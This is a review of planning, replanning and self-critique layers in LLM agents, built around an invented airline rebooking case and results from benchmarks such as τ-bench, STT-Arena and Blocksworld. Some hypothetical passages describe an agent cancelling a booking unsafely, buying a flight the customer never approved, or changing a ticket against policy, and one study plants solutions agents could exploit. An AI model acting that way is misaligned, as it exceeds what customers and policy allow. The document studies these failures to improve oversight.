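# Meta-planning and self-critique in AI agents: what they add, what they cost, and whether they reduce the need for human oversight

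## What planning and self-critique layers add to an agent

An AI agent is a large language model that works towards a goal by taking actions and reading the results. It can search a database, run code or book a seat, and it continues until it finishes or some rule stops it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the model and a harness, the ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of the task. Many engineers call the harness a scaffold.

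A planning or self-critique layer added to that scaffold makes the agent write a plan, an explicit list of steps or subgoals. A model or program then monitors the plan, judges it and revises it when circumstances change. Developers add these layers hoping that the agent will finish more tasks and leave fewer mistakes for people to catch. But the layers also add expense and delay, and their judgements can be wrong.

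### The plain agent loop

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of agent designs by Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), describes the loop that nearly all these systems share. At each step, the agent receives a partial observation of the world's state and adds it to its memory, along with its previous reasoning and the feedback from its last action. The model reasons from that memory, then picks an action based on that reasoning. The action changes the world and produces feedback, and the cycle repeats.

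The best-known version is ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) expanded the set of actions open to the model from A to A ∪ L, where L is anything the model could write in words. An item from L is called a "thought". It changes nothing outside the agent and returns no observation; it only adds to the text that the model reads at the next step. A plan in ReAct is therefore text that the model can rewrite at any step. But nothing in the loop forces the model to check the plan against the present facts, so at step 20 it may still be following a plan from step 2, even though those facts have changed. In one frequent error in the ReAct experiments, the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

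### A rebooking that goes wrong

Suppose an airline's customer-service agent is serving a customer who holds a basic economy ticket for a flight the airline has cancelled. The rules in this invented case come from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of test tasks in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy. The agent may not change the flights on a basic economy ticket, but it may cancel any reservation if the airline cancelled the flight. Before it alters the booking database, it must list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer. It must transfer the customer to a human if and only if it cannot handle the request with its own tools. The agent is responsible for following the rules on changes and cancellations because the tools do not enforce them.

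A sensible plan has five steps:

1. Look up the reservation and confirm that the airline cancelled the flight.
2. Find a connection with free seats.
3. Describe the cancellation and the new booking to the customer, and get a yes.
4. Cancel the old reservation.
5. Book the new one.

After step 3, the second leg of the new connection sells out. (This event is an addition to τ-bench, where only tool calls change the database.) A plain agent can still go on to step 4 because that step comes next in its text. It cancels the old reservation, and then the booking call fails, leaving the customer with no reservation and a refund due in five to seven business days. The agent might then repeat the same booking call or buy a more expensive flight that the customer never approved.

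If the layer works, a layered agent checks seat availability again before step 4, because it cannot undo a cancellation. It finds that the leg is no longer available and keeps the old reservation for now. It then searches again, checks the new itinerary against the fare policy, and asks the customer to approve it, because the earlier approval was for a different flight. If it finds no acceptable route that it is authorized to book, it transfers the customer to a human.

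*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on something very close to the situation in which the plain agent blundered. Its 227 tasks contain triggers that change the environment partway through. In one, the agent has to buy the cheapest ticket while prices are moving. The best model, Claude-4.6-Opus, completed 35.39% of the tasks. One recurring error was "Stale-State Execution", in which the agent carries on with a plan that the change has made useless. The overall score is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the tasks would be hard even if nothing changed.

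Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, separated the two effects with paired tasks. They took command-line tasks that an agent had already solved, identified an assumption behind the solution (for example, that a folder accepts new files), and made it false without telling the agent. The goal and the grading stayed the same. On 140 such pairs, GPT-5.5's score fell from 97.0% to 74.5%, and the average score across seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. On a separate set of 87 pairs, GPT-5.5 lost only 9.1 points. Singh and colleagues kept a changed task only if GPT-5.5 could solve it at least once, which guards against impossible tasks but probably favors GPT-5.5 in the comparison.

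Their agents had often encountered evidence of the change. The stronger ones used it to diagnose the problem and change strategy, while the weaker ones repeated the failed approach and gave up early. When the instructions stated the change, without advising how to respond, the agents recovered a substantial part of the loss. Other experiments support this finding. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents gave identical assessments of their environment before and after a change in 36.3% of the eligible episodes, and GPT-6-Luna did so in 65.6%. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and Sherborne (2026) planted complete solutions in the agents' environments. In one set of tasks, the agents saw the documentation for the solution in over 90% of attempts but exploited it in fewer than 7%. That result is harder to interpret, since a model might ignore a planted answer because its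 training discourages cheating.

More checking does not always help. According to *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), some agents overcommit to early guesses and fail to adjust when conditions change, while others verify so much that they may finish fewer tasks.

### The four jobs of the layer

The layered agent at the airline does four jobs, and a system can do some of them without the others.

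The layer has to monitor progress by comparing what has happened with what was expected under the plan. In the example, this is the second look at the seats.

In self-critique, a model judges its own plan, action or answer, and usually then revises it. Self-critique is intrinsic if the model has no outside evidence, such as a test result or a reply from a booking system. A critic is any model that judges an agent's work, whether it is the same model under a different prompt or a separate model.

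The agent has to replan, which means replacing or repairing its current plan during the task. In doing so, it may draw on a reflection, a text in which it reviews what it has done so that it can do better in the next step or attempt.

Finally, the agent has to decide whether to continue, stop or ask. Stopping to hand a decision to a person is called escalation. STT-Arena tests this directly by including tasks in which no valid route to the goal remains. The agent succeeds at these only by recognising that and telling the user.

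Meta-planning is the wider name for decisions about the planning itself: how to plan, when to keep a plan and when to change it.

### Monitoring and control

Psychologists described a similar arrangement long before language models. Metacognition is the capacity to judge and regulate one's own thinking, as when a student decides that a chapter needs another hour. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, modelled it with two levels. The object level does the work, and the meta-level contains a running model of the object level. Monitoring passes information up to the meta-level, which uses control to start, continue or end actions at the object level. Control returns no information by itself, so it needs monitoring. Monitoring can exist without control, in what Nelson and Narens call a "spylike" mechanism, such as a time traveller who may watch history but not affect it.

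For the airline agent, the object level is the loop that searches and books. Monitoring means watching progress and judging the plan, and control means revising the plan and deciding whether to continue. *Metacognition*, an encyclopedia entry (Proust, 2025), links this scheme to the test-operate-test-exit loop from 1960, in which a system compares its present state with the goal, acts on the difference, compares again, and stops when no difference remains. The plain airline agent does not compare again after acting.

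Nelson and Narens also report a result that matters for designing stopping rules. In an earlier experiment, students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, but they later recalled only 49%. The students could control how long they studied, but they monitored their learning poorly and stopped too early.

Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, apply the two-level scheme to language-model agents. They list planning, memory, tools and control flow as the standard components, and argue that current frameworks usually lack a further layer that monitors and regulates the whole run. They think retry loops come closest, but these usually fix a local answer without changing the rest of the run. They also cite evidence that models have signals about their own reliability but fail to use them when choosing actions. They propose measurements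 but run no experiment, so the paper supports the claim that this layer is missing but doesn't show whether adding it would fix the problem.

In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a review of the field, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers often use "metacognition" to mean plain reflection and revision, which fit the psychological concept only loosely. They conclude that language models are not yet capable of robust metacognition. A "metacognitive module" may therefore be only a second prompt telling the model to check its answer. Knowing which of the four jobs the module does, and what evidence it has to work with, is more informative than the label.

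### From added prompts to trained behaviour

ReAct, introduced in 2022, has an agent write out its reasoning between actions. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes its gains to the close similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the test tasks. Two methods from 2023 add self-critique. In Reflexion, an agent writes a review of a failed attempt and reads it before the next one, while in Self-Refine, a single model drafts, criticises and rewrites its own output.

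Since 2024 developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer, and in that reasoning the models often try an approach, find a fault and backtrack. The models therefore do some of the work that a separate planning or critique layer used to do. Older experimental results may not apply to them, because a critic that helped a 2023 model may only repeat work that a newer one already does. Liu and colleagues describe studies in which reasoning models critique themselves without any added scaffold, but also studies in which this reflection barely changes the model's confidence.

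Built-in reasoning also does not make an agent recheck its environment. GPT-5.5, a newer model with built-in reasoning, still lost 22.5 points when Singh and colleagues invalidated its assumptions. More reasoning during the task often helped their agents, though not consistently across models. Training worked better. Success on unfamiliar changes improved when they trained models on changed environments, or to reason explicitly about whether each action was meant to inspect, diagnose, revise or verify. Such training may well move more of the planning and self-critique layer into the model.

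Some of the older methods were unsuited to airline customer service. In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues left out retrying after reflection because an agent gets only one chance to serve a real customer, and they thought elaborate planning might be too slow for a live conversation. They also tested a "think" function, but it didn't improve results with 2024 models.

### When the checker is wrong

A critic can accept wrong work (a false pass) or reject correct work (a false alarm). Suppose the agent changes the flights on the basic economy ticket instead of cancelling it. The policy forbids this, but the tool does not check the fare rule, so the change goes through, and a critic that looks only at the tool's reply will accept it. For a false alarm, suppose the critic applies the rule that a basic economy ticket can normally be cancelled only with travel insurance, but overlooks the exception for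 flights the airline cancelled. It will then block a valid plan.

A sound verifier is a program that accepts a plan only if the plan is valid under the stated rules. For the airline, it would check the fare class, the flight's status, the seat count and the customer's recorded agreement. If its data are correct, it gives no false passes against the written rules, but it may still give false alarms. It also can't catch problems the rules don't cover, such as a layover too short for a customer who uses a wheelchair.

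An oracle is a perfect judge that researchers use in experiments to find the best result that checking could give. Each τ-bench task comes with the correct final state of the database, which the agent cannot see. If an experimenter let a critic consult it, the critic would be close to an oracle, and the agent's score would show the upper limit for this kind of checking. An airline has no such answer key when an agent makes a booking. The key is also incomplete, because an agent can reach the correct final state without getting the customer's approval.

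### What the evidence has to show

Someone deciding whether to build a planning or self-critique layer first needs to know whether it raises success at a fair cost. Small comparisons can mislead. On 50 of the τ-bench airline tasks, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists OpenAI's o4-mini at 22.0% with low reasoning effort and 18.0% with high. The difference is two tasks, which is far too few to show that extra reasoning hurts. The choice of model mattered much more. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 54.0% in the same scaffold, at $180.49 for the run against about $20 for either setting of o4-mini. A layer is therefore worth its cost only if it helps more than spending the same money on a better model.

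An evaluation should also test whether the layer lets people check less, because a higher average success rate does not show that. Yao and colleagues measured consistency with a score they call pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate tries at the same task. If c of n recorded tries succeeded, the estimate for that task is C(c,k)/C(n,k), the share of all possible groups of k tries that contain no failure. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded on a single try more than 60% of the time, but it succeeded on all eight tries less than 25% of the time. If nobody can tell in advance which runs will fail, people have to check every run.

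A critic could change that by sorting the runs. In an invented example, an agent makes 100 rebookings and gets 80 right. The critic wrongly rejects 10% of the correct ones and wrongly accepts 25% of the bad ones, so it accepts 72 correct bookings and 5 bad ones and sends the other 23 to a person. Staff now review 23 cases instead of 100, and the error rate among accepted bookings is about 6.5%, compared with 20% with no checking. Whether the airline can accept those five errors depends on how much each one harms the customer and whether anyone finds it in time to fix it.

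## Choosing a plan format and a place for revision

The airline agent's five-step plan was a numbered list in plain English. It could also have been a short program or a set of formal statements about what each step requires and changes. Some formats are much easier to check than others. A developer must also decide what event triggers a revision and how much of the old plan to keep.

### The same step in free text and in PDDL

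In free text, step 4 of the plan might read:

> Cancel the customer's old reservation once they have agreed to the new itinerary.

A language model can write and follow this sentence without any preparation, but it leaves out that the new seats must still be free and that the policy permits the cancellation only because the airline cancelled the flight.

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, dates from 1998 and comes from research on automated planning. Each action in PDDL has preconditions, which must be true before the agent takes it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The same step could look like this:

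```
(:action cancel-old-reservation
  :parameters (?c - customer ?old - reservation ?new - itinerary)
  :precondition (and (holds ?c ?old)
                     (airline-cancelled ?old)
                     (seats-free ?new)
                     (approved ?c ?new))
  :effect (and (not (holds ?c ?old))
               (refund-due ?c ?old)))
```

The names with question marks are blanks that the agent fills in with a particular customer, reservation and itinerary. A program can compare the four preconditions with the booking system before it lets the agent act. If the connection has sold out, `seats-free` is false and the cancellation does not go ahead. This works only if something fetches the current seat count. If the program relies on the count from step 2, the precondition passes and the customer loses the reservation. Basic PDDL also assumes that only the plan's own actions change the world,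 whereas here other passengers bought the seats.

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, compared PDDL plans with free-text plans on 104 tasks on live websites. Experts had already marked the points an agent must pass through to complete each task. GPT-5-nano, a small model, turned these points into short written plans, which the researchers corrected by hand. The researchers then measured what share of the steps in a model's own plan corresponded to a step in the corrected plan. With GPT-5-nano as the planner, 84.6% of the PDDL steps did, compared with 70.6% of the free-text steps.

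The free-text plans were also longer, averaging 5.51 steps, compared with 4.39 for the PDDL plans and 3.04 for the human plans. For a task to find the current deals at an amusement park, the human plan had two steps and the PDDL plan had three. The free-text plan had five, ending with an unrequested report on each deal's discount, eligibility and redemption.

The advantage of PDDL was smaller with the other two models, at 6.3 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.3 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers also used GPT-5-nano to determine which steps matched, and they report hand checks of its other judgements but not of this one.

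PDDL did not make these plans formally correct either. The model wrote the plan first, and a second prompt then instructed it to add preconditions and effects consistent with that plan. Preconditions written to fit a plan are unlikely to expose a mistake in it. The benefit probably came from a style that kept the steps short, and from the stated effects, which the agent could read while carrying out each step. For the preconditions to protect against mistakes, the airline would have to write them from its fare policy and connect them to live booking data.

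### Repairing part of the plan or replacing it

If a step fails, the agent can repair the plan locally, keeping the steps that worked and continuing from the last successful one. It can also replan globally, discarding the old plan and writing a new one from the current situation. In the system that Aghzal and colleagues tested, the model itself determined from the history whether the old plan could be repaired.

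For the airline agent, a local repair would keep the finding that the airline cancelled the flight, then search for another connection. If no connections remain, global replanning makes more sense, and the agent might plan for a refund or a transfer to a person instead of rebooking. Local repair takes less computation and preserves useful work, along with any mistakes in the steps it keeps.

An early design from 2023 falls between the two. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, in *AdaPlanner*, had the model write its plan as a Python function. Each subgoal in the function ends with an assertion, a line that stops the program if a stated condition is false. The agent then works as follows:

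1. It runs the actions for one subgoal and checks the assertion.
2. If the result is as predicted, the plan stands. The model may still extract a detail from the result for later steps, such as which of several objects to pick up.
3. If the assertion fails, the program sends the model an error report with the agent's location, what it is holding and its last three interactions.
4. The model rewrites the whole plan and chooses the step from which to resume.

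Sun and colleagues call step 2 "in-plan refinement", but it doesn't change the plan; only a failed assertion does. In their example, an agent in a simulated house tries to wash a lettuce before going to the sink. The assertion fails, the new plan adds the trip to the sink, and the agent resumes at the third step instead of restarting the task. The program keeps the values saved before the failure. This avoids repeating work in the household task, but an airline agent that resumed this way could carry an outdated seat count into its new plan.

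The results come from an earlier generation of models. AdaPlanner with GPT-3.5 completed 80.60% of 134 household tasks, compared with 47.76% for ReAct and 52.99% for Reflexion. With the older GPT-3, AdaPlanner completed 91.79% overall but only 47.06% of the tasks that involved two objects. A version of Reflexion that used both GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 completed 94.12% of those two-object tasks.

When the researchers wrote the plans in natural language instead of code, success fell from 81% to 46% on the household tasks and from 93% to 66% on a set of small computer tasks. It is hard to know how much of the drop came from the notation itself, because a plan in code can run its own checks and the natural-language version probably lost that ability too.

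In *Devil's Advocate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) argued that agents revised their plans too quickly, often when the plan was fine and the agent had only carried out one action badly. Their agent therefore prepares alternatives before it acts. After it chooses an action, they prompt it to say what it should do if that choice is wrong. The alternatives go onto a stack with the first choice on top, and the agent always takes the top item.

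After each action, the model compares the page before and after and judges whether the action served the current subtask. If it didn't, the agent returns to the earlier page and tries the next alternative. The agent writes a new plan only when the stack is empty and the task is still unfinished. Despite the paper's title, the model is prompted only to propose a different action, not to argue against its choice or list what could go wrong.

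In one task, the agent had to find the colour of a picture frame that a customer had bought in September 2022. It opened an order from that month, found no frame, and went back and opened another order. The plan was sound throughout, so rewriting it would have wasted effort.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4 on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated shopping, forum, map and software sites. After seven rounds, their agent had completed 23.5% of the tasks, compared with 22.7% for a tree-search agent, which explores several possible sequences of actions, and 19.8% for a simpler agent that planned and then acted. The lead over tree search is only about six tasks. The agents differed more in how often they revised their plans, averaging 0.64 revisions per task for Wang's agent, 1.16 for tree search and 2.03 for the simpler agent. Preparing alternatives therefore reduced plan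 revisions without lowering the success rate, though the agent took more actions in each attempt.

All of this works only if the agent can return to an earlier state. A web agent can usually reload an earlier page, so the airline agent could safely try alternatives while it searches for flights, but not once it reaches the cancellation in step 4.

When the agent did write a new plan, it sometimes repeated the old mistake. One task was to draft a refund request on a contact form with a single box for the message. The first plan told the agent to type the order number, the reason and the amount into three separate fields that the form didn't have. The revised plan gave the full order number and amount and a better explanation, but still put them in separate fields.

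A numbered list also handled repetition poorly, for instance when the agent had to like every post by a particular user. Sun and colleagues' Python plans could express repetition as a loop, such as one that had the agent check each cupboard until it found a lettuce.

### Giving the planning to a separate model

In the designs described so far, one model both plans and acts. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between a planner, which writes high-level steps, and an executor, which turns each step into clicks and typing. After every action, whether or not there was an error, the planner writes a new plan based on the new page, its earlier plans and the actions so far.

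Suppose a user asks the agent to follow the top contributor to a software project. The first plan can only include a step to find out who that person is. After the executor opens the list of contributors, the planner can put the name into the next plan, so the plan also works as the agent's memory.

The researchers tested the parts separately on 165 WebArena tasks, using versions of Llama 3.3 70B with and without extra training for each role:

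| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 9.85% | 36.97% |
| Untrained | 14.21% | 23.63% |
| Trained, with one fixed plan | 29.63% | 43.63% |
| Trained, with a new plan after every action | 44.24% | 53.94% |

Adding an untrained planner to the trained executor reduced its success rate by more than 13 points. Erdogan and colleagues think the planner, which had not learned how these websites worked, wrote plans that confused the executor. Training it on the benchmark's 1,113 example plans did not help, because it overfitted to them. The planner improved only after they added both plans based on further recorded runs and 15,000 more synthetic plans. Adding an off-the-shelf planner to a specialised agent could therefore make the agent worse.

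Replanning added about 10 points with the trained executor and almost 15 with the untrained one. Some of that gain may come from the replanning model's training on additional examples of revised plans. The best score rose to 57.58% when both models also wrote out their reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that replanning after every action is slow, and suggest letting the executor decide when it needs a new plan.

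Newer evidence suggests that executors are bad at making that decision. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested executors on subgoals that they could not complete from their current position. GPT-5.6-sol correctly handed control back to the planner in its first response only 0.4% of the time. Supplying the relevant facts about the situation raised the rate to 94.5%, while irrelevant text and random facts made no difference. The model could respond correctly to a blocked subgoal but usually failed to recognise one without those facts.

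Another problem with splitting the roles is that the planner and executor can interpret the same scene differently. In one box-pushing puzzle, the executor's estimate of a box's position was one column too far right. It pushed the box twice instead of once, which made the puzzle impossible to solve. Li and colleagues found at least one such mismatch in 85% of the failed runs they analysed.

That figure overstates how decisive the problem is. When GPT-5.6-sol played both roles from screenshots, the two roles disagreed at 41.6% of handoffs. If disagreements occurred independently at that rate, a run with four handoffs would have an 88% chance of containing at least one, whether it succeeded or failed. The experiments in which the researchers supplied correct facts are better evidence that misreading the scene causes failures.

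Their remedy is to have the planner and executor reconsider when they disagree about the current state. Each fills in the same short form describing that state, and an ordinary program compares the answers. If they conflict, the program pauses the run and shows both models the disputed items. The models discuss them and can change the subgoal or the next action. On MiniGrid, a set of grid-world tasks, this raised success from 38.6% to 54.4% with GPT-5.6-sol planning and the related GPT-5.6-terra acting. On 361 desktop tasks, the gain was at most one percentage point. The method also can't detect an error that both models share, so if the airline's planner and executor read the same outdated page, they will agree that the seats are free.

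The same study found that splitting the roles can lower performance. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-32B either as a single agent or as a planner and executor, with the same amount of training text. The single agent solved 60.1% of the box-pushing puzzles, and the pair solved 50.7%. When the researchers trained the pair on examples of agreement and correction, its score rose to 68.4%.

### Designing the workflow as well as the plan

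*MACI* (Chang, 2025), short for Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence, proposes a meta-planner that designs a workflow for the task. It decides which roles the task requires, how they depend on each other, and which agents should monitor them. A language model can then write the actual schedule from this workflow.

Chang represents the workflow as a graph, W = (N, E). The nodes N are roles, such as cook or driver, and the edges E are dependencies between them, such as the time a turkey needs in the oven before dinner. The meta-planner builds the graph in three phases:

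1. It extracts the roles from the goals and the dependencies from the stated constraints.
2. It assigns a monitoring agent to each role and each dependency.
3. It tries different assignments, keeps a new workflow only if it gets a higher validation score, and stops when the score no longer improves.

During the task, the monitors would compare events with the plan. A delay counts as normal within a set buffer, as a warning beyond it, and as a violation past a second threshold. When events depart from the plan, the system would estimate the impact by multiplying severity by urgency for each affected role and adding the results. It would then choose the lowest-cost feasible change and update the workflow. The system can make broader revisions than the other designs because it can reassign people and add new monitors. In Chang's example, the meta-planner adds an agent that watches flight departures,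 so the family learns of a delay three hours earlier.

The evaluation is very limited, with one Thanksgiving dinner problem involving one delayed flight and two small shortest-route puzzles. Chang pasted the workflow and the problem into chat models and ran the feedback loop by hand. The run-time monitor exists only as a specification.

With the flight delayed by three hours, Claude and DeepSeek each produced a feasible schedule on the third attempt, but GPT-4o never did. It scheduled the turkey, which needed four hours in the oven, to go in after 3:00 for a 6:00 dinner, and when Chang asked it to find violations, it reported none. All the models had trouble with the delay until Chang cleared their earlier conversations and presented the delay as a new problem, so the experiment did not test whether a monitor could revise a plan already under way.

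The improved schedules on the original problem, before the delay, are also hard to attribute to the workflow, because the revised prompt included facts that the first prompt had left out, such as half an hour for collecting luggage and another half hour for renting a car. Adding those facts alone might have produced much of the improvement. MACI offers a useful list of what a workflow monitor might watch, but almost no evidence that a meta-planner would help an airline.

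### When the plan is good and the agent still fails

All these designs try to give the agent a better plan. Aghzal and colleagues also tested what happens when the plan is already good. In their system, a model writes the high-level steps, then carries out each one through actions such as clicking, typing and searching, while a checker tests whether the step has succeeded. If a step still fails after several tries, the model can replan once. The researchers measured planning, execution and replanning separately.

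To isolate execution, the researchers gave the agent the hand-corrected human plans. GPT-5-nano still succeeded on only 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 29.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17.3%. These were small, inexpensive models, and larger current ones would probably do better. But the experiment shows that a good plan can achieve little if the agent carries it out badly.

Small failure rates on individual steps add up over a plan. GPT-5-nano completed every step in 38.5% of the human plans, which had about three steps each. If steps failed independently, it would have completed about 73% of individual steps. Raising that figure to 95% would mean completing about 86% of whole plans, with no change to the plans. This calculation is rough because tasks vary in length and difficulty.

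Many of the failures were basic. GPT-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page 34.2% of the time, and 32.0% of the web addresses it tried to go to directly led nowhere. In the amusement park task, the agent had the right subgoal, to select the park from a menu, but it failed three times and clicked on the same menu again between attempts.

The format of the actions mattered here, as the format of the plan did earlier. When the model had to write out both the action and its target, 34.0% of its actions were invalid, compared with 2.0% when it chose from a numbered list of actions available on the page. But valid actions could still be wrong, and the model often picked arbitrarily from the list when it was unsure.

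One round of replanning raised both the share of subgoals completed and the overall success rate, but it made the plans less like the human ones. The share of free-text steps that matched a human step fell from 70.6% to 65.0%. For PDDL plans, the matching share stayed at 84.6%, but the share of human steps missing from the plan rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. After exploring the site, the agent seems to have written steps it could carry out there, even if a person would have described the task differently.

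Some of the change may come from how the researchers set up replanning. If the model kept its old plan, their prompt had it list only the remaining steps, so completed steps could look as if they were missing. The researchers also compared replanning with no replanning, not with a second attempt at the same plan, so some of the improvement may come from having another try.

GPT-5-nano judged the results for all three models, including its own. The researchers checked samples by hand and agreed with 43 of its 50 final verdicts and 41 of its 50 step checks. A difference of a few points between two agents is therefore weak evidence that one is better. Errors in the step checks also affect the run itself, because the agent will not replan if the checker wrongly accepts a failed step.

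Whether planning or execution is the main bottleneck depends on which one a team has already improved. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that it is execution. Erdogan and colleagues suspected planning, because nearly doubling their executor's training data added only 0.61 points when it worked without a planner. But that executor had already learned from 1,113 examples on the same websites, which had raised its success rate from 9.85% to 36.36%. Even with their best planner, training the executor added almost 10 points.

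Replanning can help an agent get past an obstacle if there is another way to do the task, but it can't make the agent better at using a menu or reading a page. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the weakest at execution and gained the least from replanning. An airline agent that keeps entering the wrong date in the booking form will make the same mistake under a new plan, because every plan for rebooking requires that form.

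A developer can test for this before building a planning layer by giving the agent correct, handwritten plans for a few dozen tasks and counting how many it completes. If the agent fails most of them, better tools or a stronger model will probably help more than a planner.

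## Checking a plan before acting on it

An agent's own plan may be wrong, so a careful system checks it before the agent acts. The checker can be a sound verifier or a language model, often the same one that wrote the plan. Experiments with GPT-4 in 2023 suggested that models were bad at checking their own plans. Later experiments, with newer models and better instructions, found that self-checking greatly improved results on puzzles with exact rules.

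### The loop on a five-block puzzle

Many of these experiments use Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a robot hand moves one block at a time to build a required arrangement. In an example from Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, block 4 is on the table with blocks 1, 2 and 5 stacked on it in that order. Block 3 is alone on the table. The goal is to have block 3 on block 2, block 2 on block 5, and block 1 on block 4. One of the model's attempts was:

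1. Lift block 5 off block 2.
2. Put block 5 on the table.
3. Lift block 2 off block 1.
4. Stack block 2 on block 5.
5. Pick up block 3 from the table.
6. Stack block 3 on block 2.
7. Pick up block 1 from the table.
8. Stack block 1 on block 4.

Step 7 fails. Picking up a block requires that the hand is empty, nothing is on the block, and the block is on the table. The first two preconditions hold, but block 1 has been on block 4 since the start. The arrangement was already complete after step 6, so deleting the last two steps would fix the plan.

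A program can find this error mechanically. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, give the standard definition of a valid plan. A state s is the set of facts that are true at some moment. The agent can take an action a only if all its preconditions are among the current facts, or pre(a) ⊆ s. If the action makes the facts add(a) true and the facts del(a) false, the next state is

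γ(s, a) = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

which is the old state with some facts removed and others added. A plan is valid if the agent can take every action in turn and the final state contains all the goals. VAL, a program that planning researchers have used since the early 2000s, performs this calculation and is therefore a sound verifier.

Bohnet and colleagues gave the same job to the language model that wrote the plan:

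1. The model reads the rules, the problem, and any earlier plans with their critiques, and writes a plan.
2. In a separate prompt, the same model reads the rules, the problem and the new plan. For each action, it lists the preconditions, checks them, and writes out the resulting state. It ends with a verdict on the whole plan.
3. If the verdict is that the plan is correct, the loop stops and returns the plan.
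4. Otherwise, the program adds the plan and the critique to the history and goes back to step 1, up to ten more times.

If the rounds run out, the loop returns the latest plan even though the critic rejected it. That is reasonable in an experiment that scores every answer, but an airline would want the agent to stop and hand the case to a person.

In the block puzzle, the critic rejected three plans and then approved one that lifted block 1 off block 4 and put it straight back. The plan is valid, and VAL would accept it too, because neither checker tests for wasted steps. In an earlier round, the critic correctly rejected a plan that tried to pick up block 2 with another block on top, but it also gave a false reason, that block 2 was not on the table.

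If the critic rejects a good plan, the model writes another in the next round, which may be good or bad. If the critic accepts a bad plan, the loop ends, so no later round can correct the mistake.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested a loop of this kind on 100 Blocksworld problems, with GPT-4 as both planner and critic and a limit of 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 40 problems with one plan per problem and no critique, 55 with self-critique, and 88 with VAL as the critic.

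At the end of the self-critique runs, GPT-4 had approved 54 of the 55 valid plans, but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones. So 38 of its 92 approvals, or 41%, were wrong.

The rate of 38 in 45 makes the critic look worse than it was, because the researchers scored it only on the last plan for each problem, and the loop stops as soon as the critic approves a plan. GPT-4 wrote an average of 3.48 plans per problem, so this count leaves out about 250 earlier plans that the critic rejected. The 41% figure does not have this problem, since it describes the plans a user would have received.

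*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that GPT-4 had a false-pass rate of 18.6% when judging a separate set of 500 Blocksworld plans. Even at that rate, if the model writes five bad plans in a row and the critic's errors are independent, the critic has a 64% chance of approving at least one.

Stechly and colleagues tested the model on three other tasks. In Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with misleading names for the actions and facts. The table shows the percentage of 100 problems solved in each task, followed by the critic's error rates.

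| Task | First answer | Self-critique | Sound verifier that reports the first error | Sound verifier with 15 fresh tries | Critic's false passes | Critic's false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

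Answers after self-critique were worse than first answers in three of the four tasks, although two of those drops were only a few problems. The clear drop was in graph colouring, where the critic rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so the loop discarded correct answers and usually ended with a wrong one.

For the fresh tries, the researchers sent GPT-4 the same prompt repeatedly, with no feedback, until the sound verifier accepted an answer. This produced much of the improvement, and Stechly and colleagues concluded that the content of the criticism mattered less than having enough guesses and a reliable verifier. Blocksworld was an exception. GPT-4 solved 60% of the problems when the verifier reported only that a plan was wrong and 87% when it also identified the first error, compared with 72% for 25 fresh tries.

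Generating extra answers helped little without a verifier to check them. GPT-4 solved 42% of Blocksworld problems when the researchers took the most common of its 15 answers to each, compared with 40% when it gave a single answer.

### Leaving the verdict to a program

*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) argues that a language model's verdict on a plan need not be more reliable than the plan itself, because the model produces both by approximate recall of its training text. Many people had expected self-critique to work because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. A Sudoku, for example, may take an hour to solve but a minute to check. Kambhampati replies that this advantage applies to a procedure that actually carries out the check. He adds that some of the enthusiasm for self-critique came from tasks such as improving essays, where no program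 can determine whether the critique helped.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system in which a language model suggests plans and a group of critics examines each one. Hard critics, which must be sound programs, check correctness, such as the order of steps, timing and resource use. Soft critics, which can be language models, evaluate matters such as style or the user's preferences. A controller combines the objections into the next prompt. The system accepts a plan only when every hard critic has approved it.

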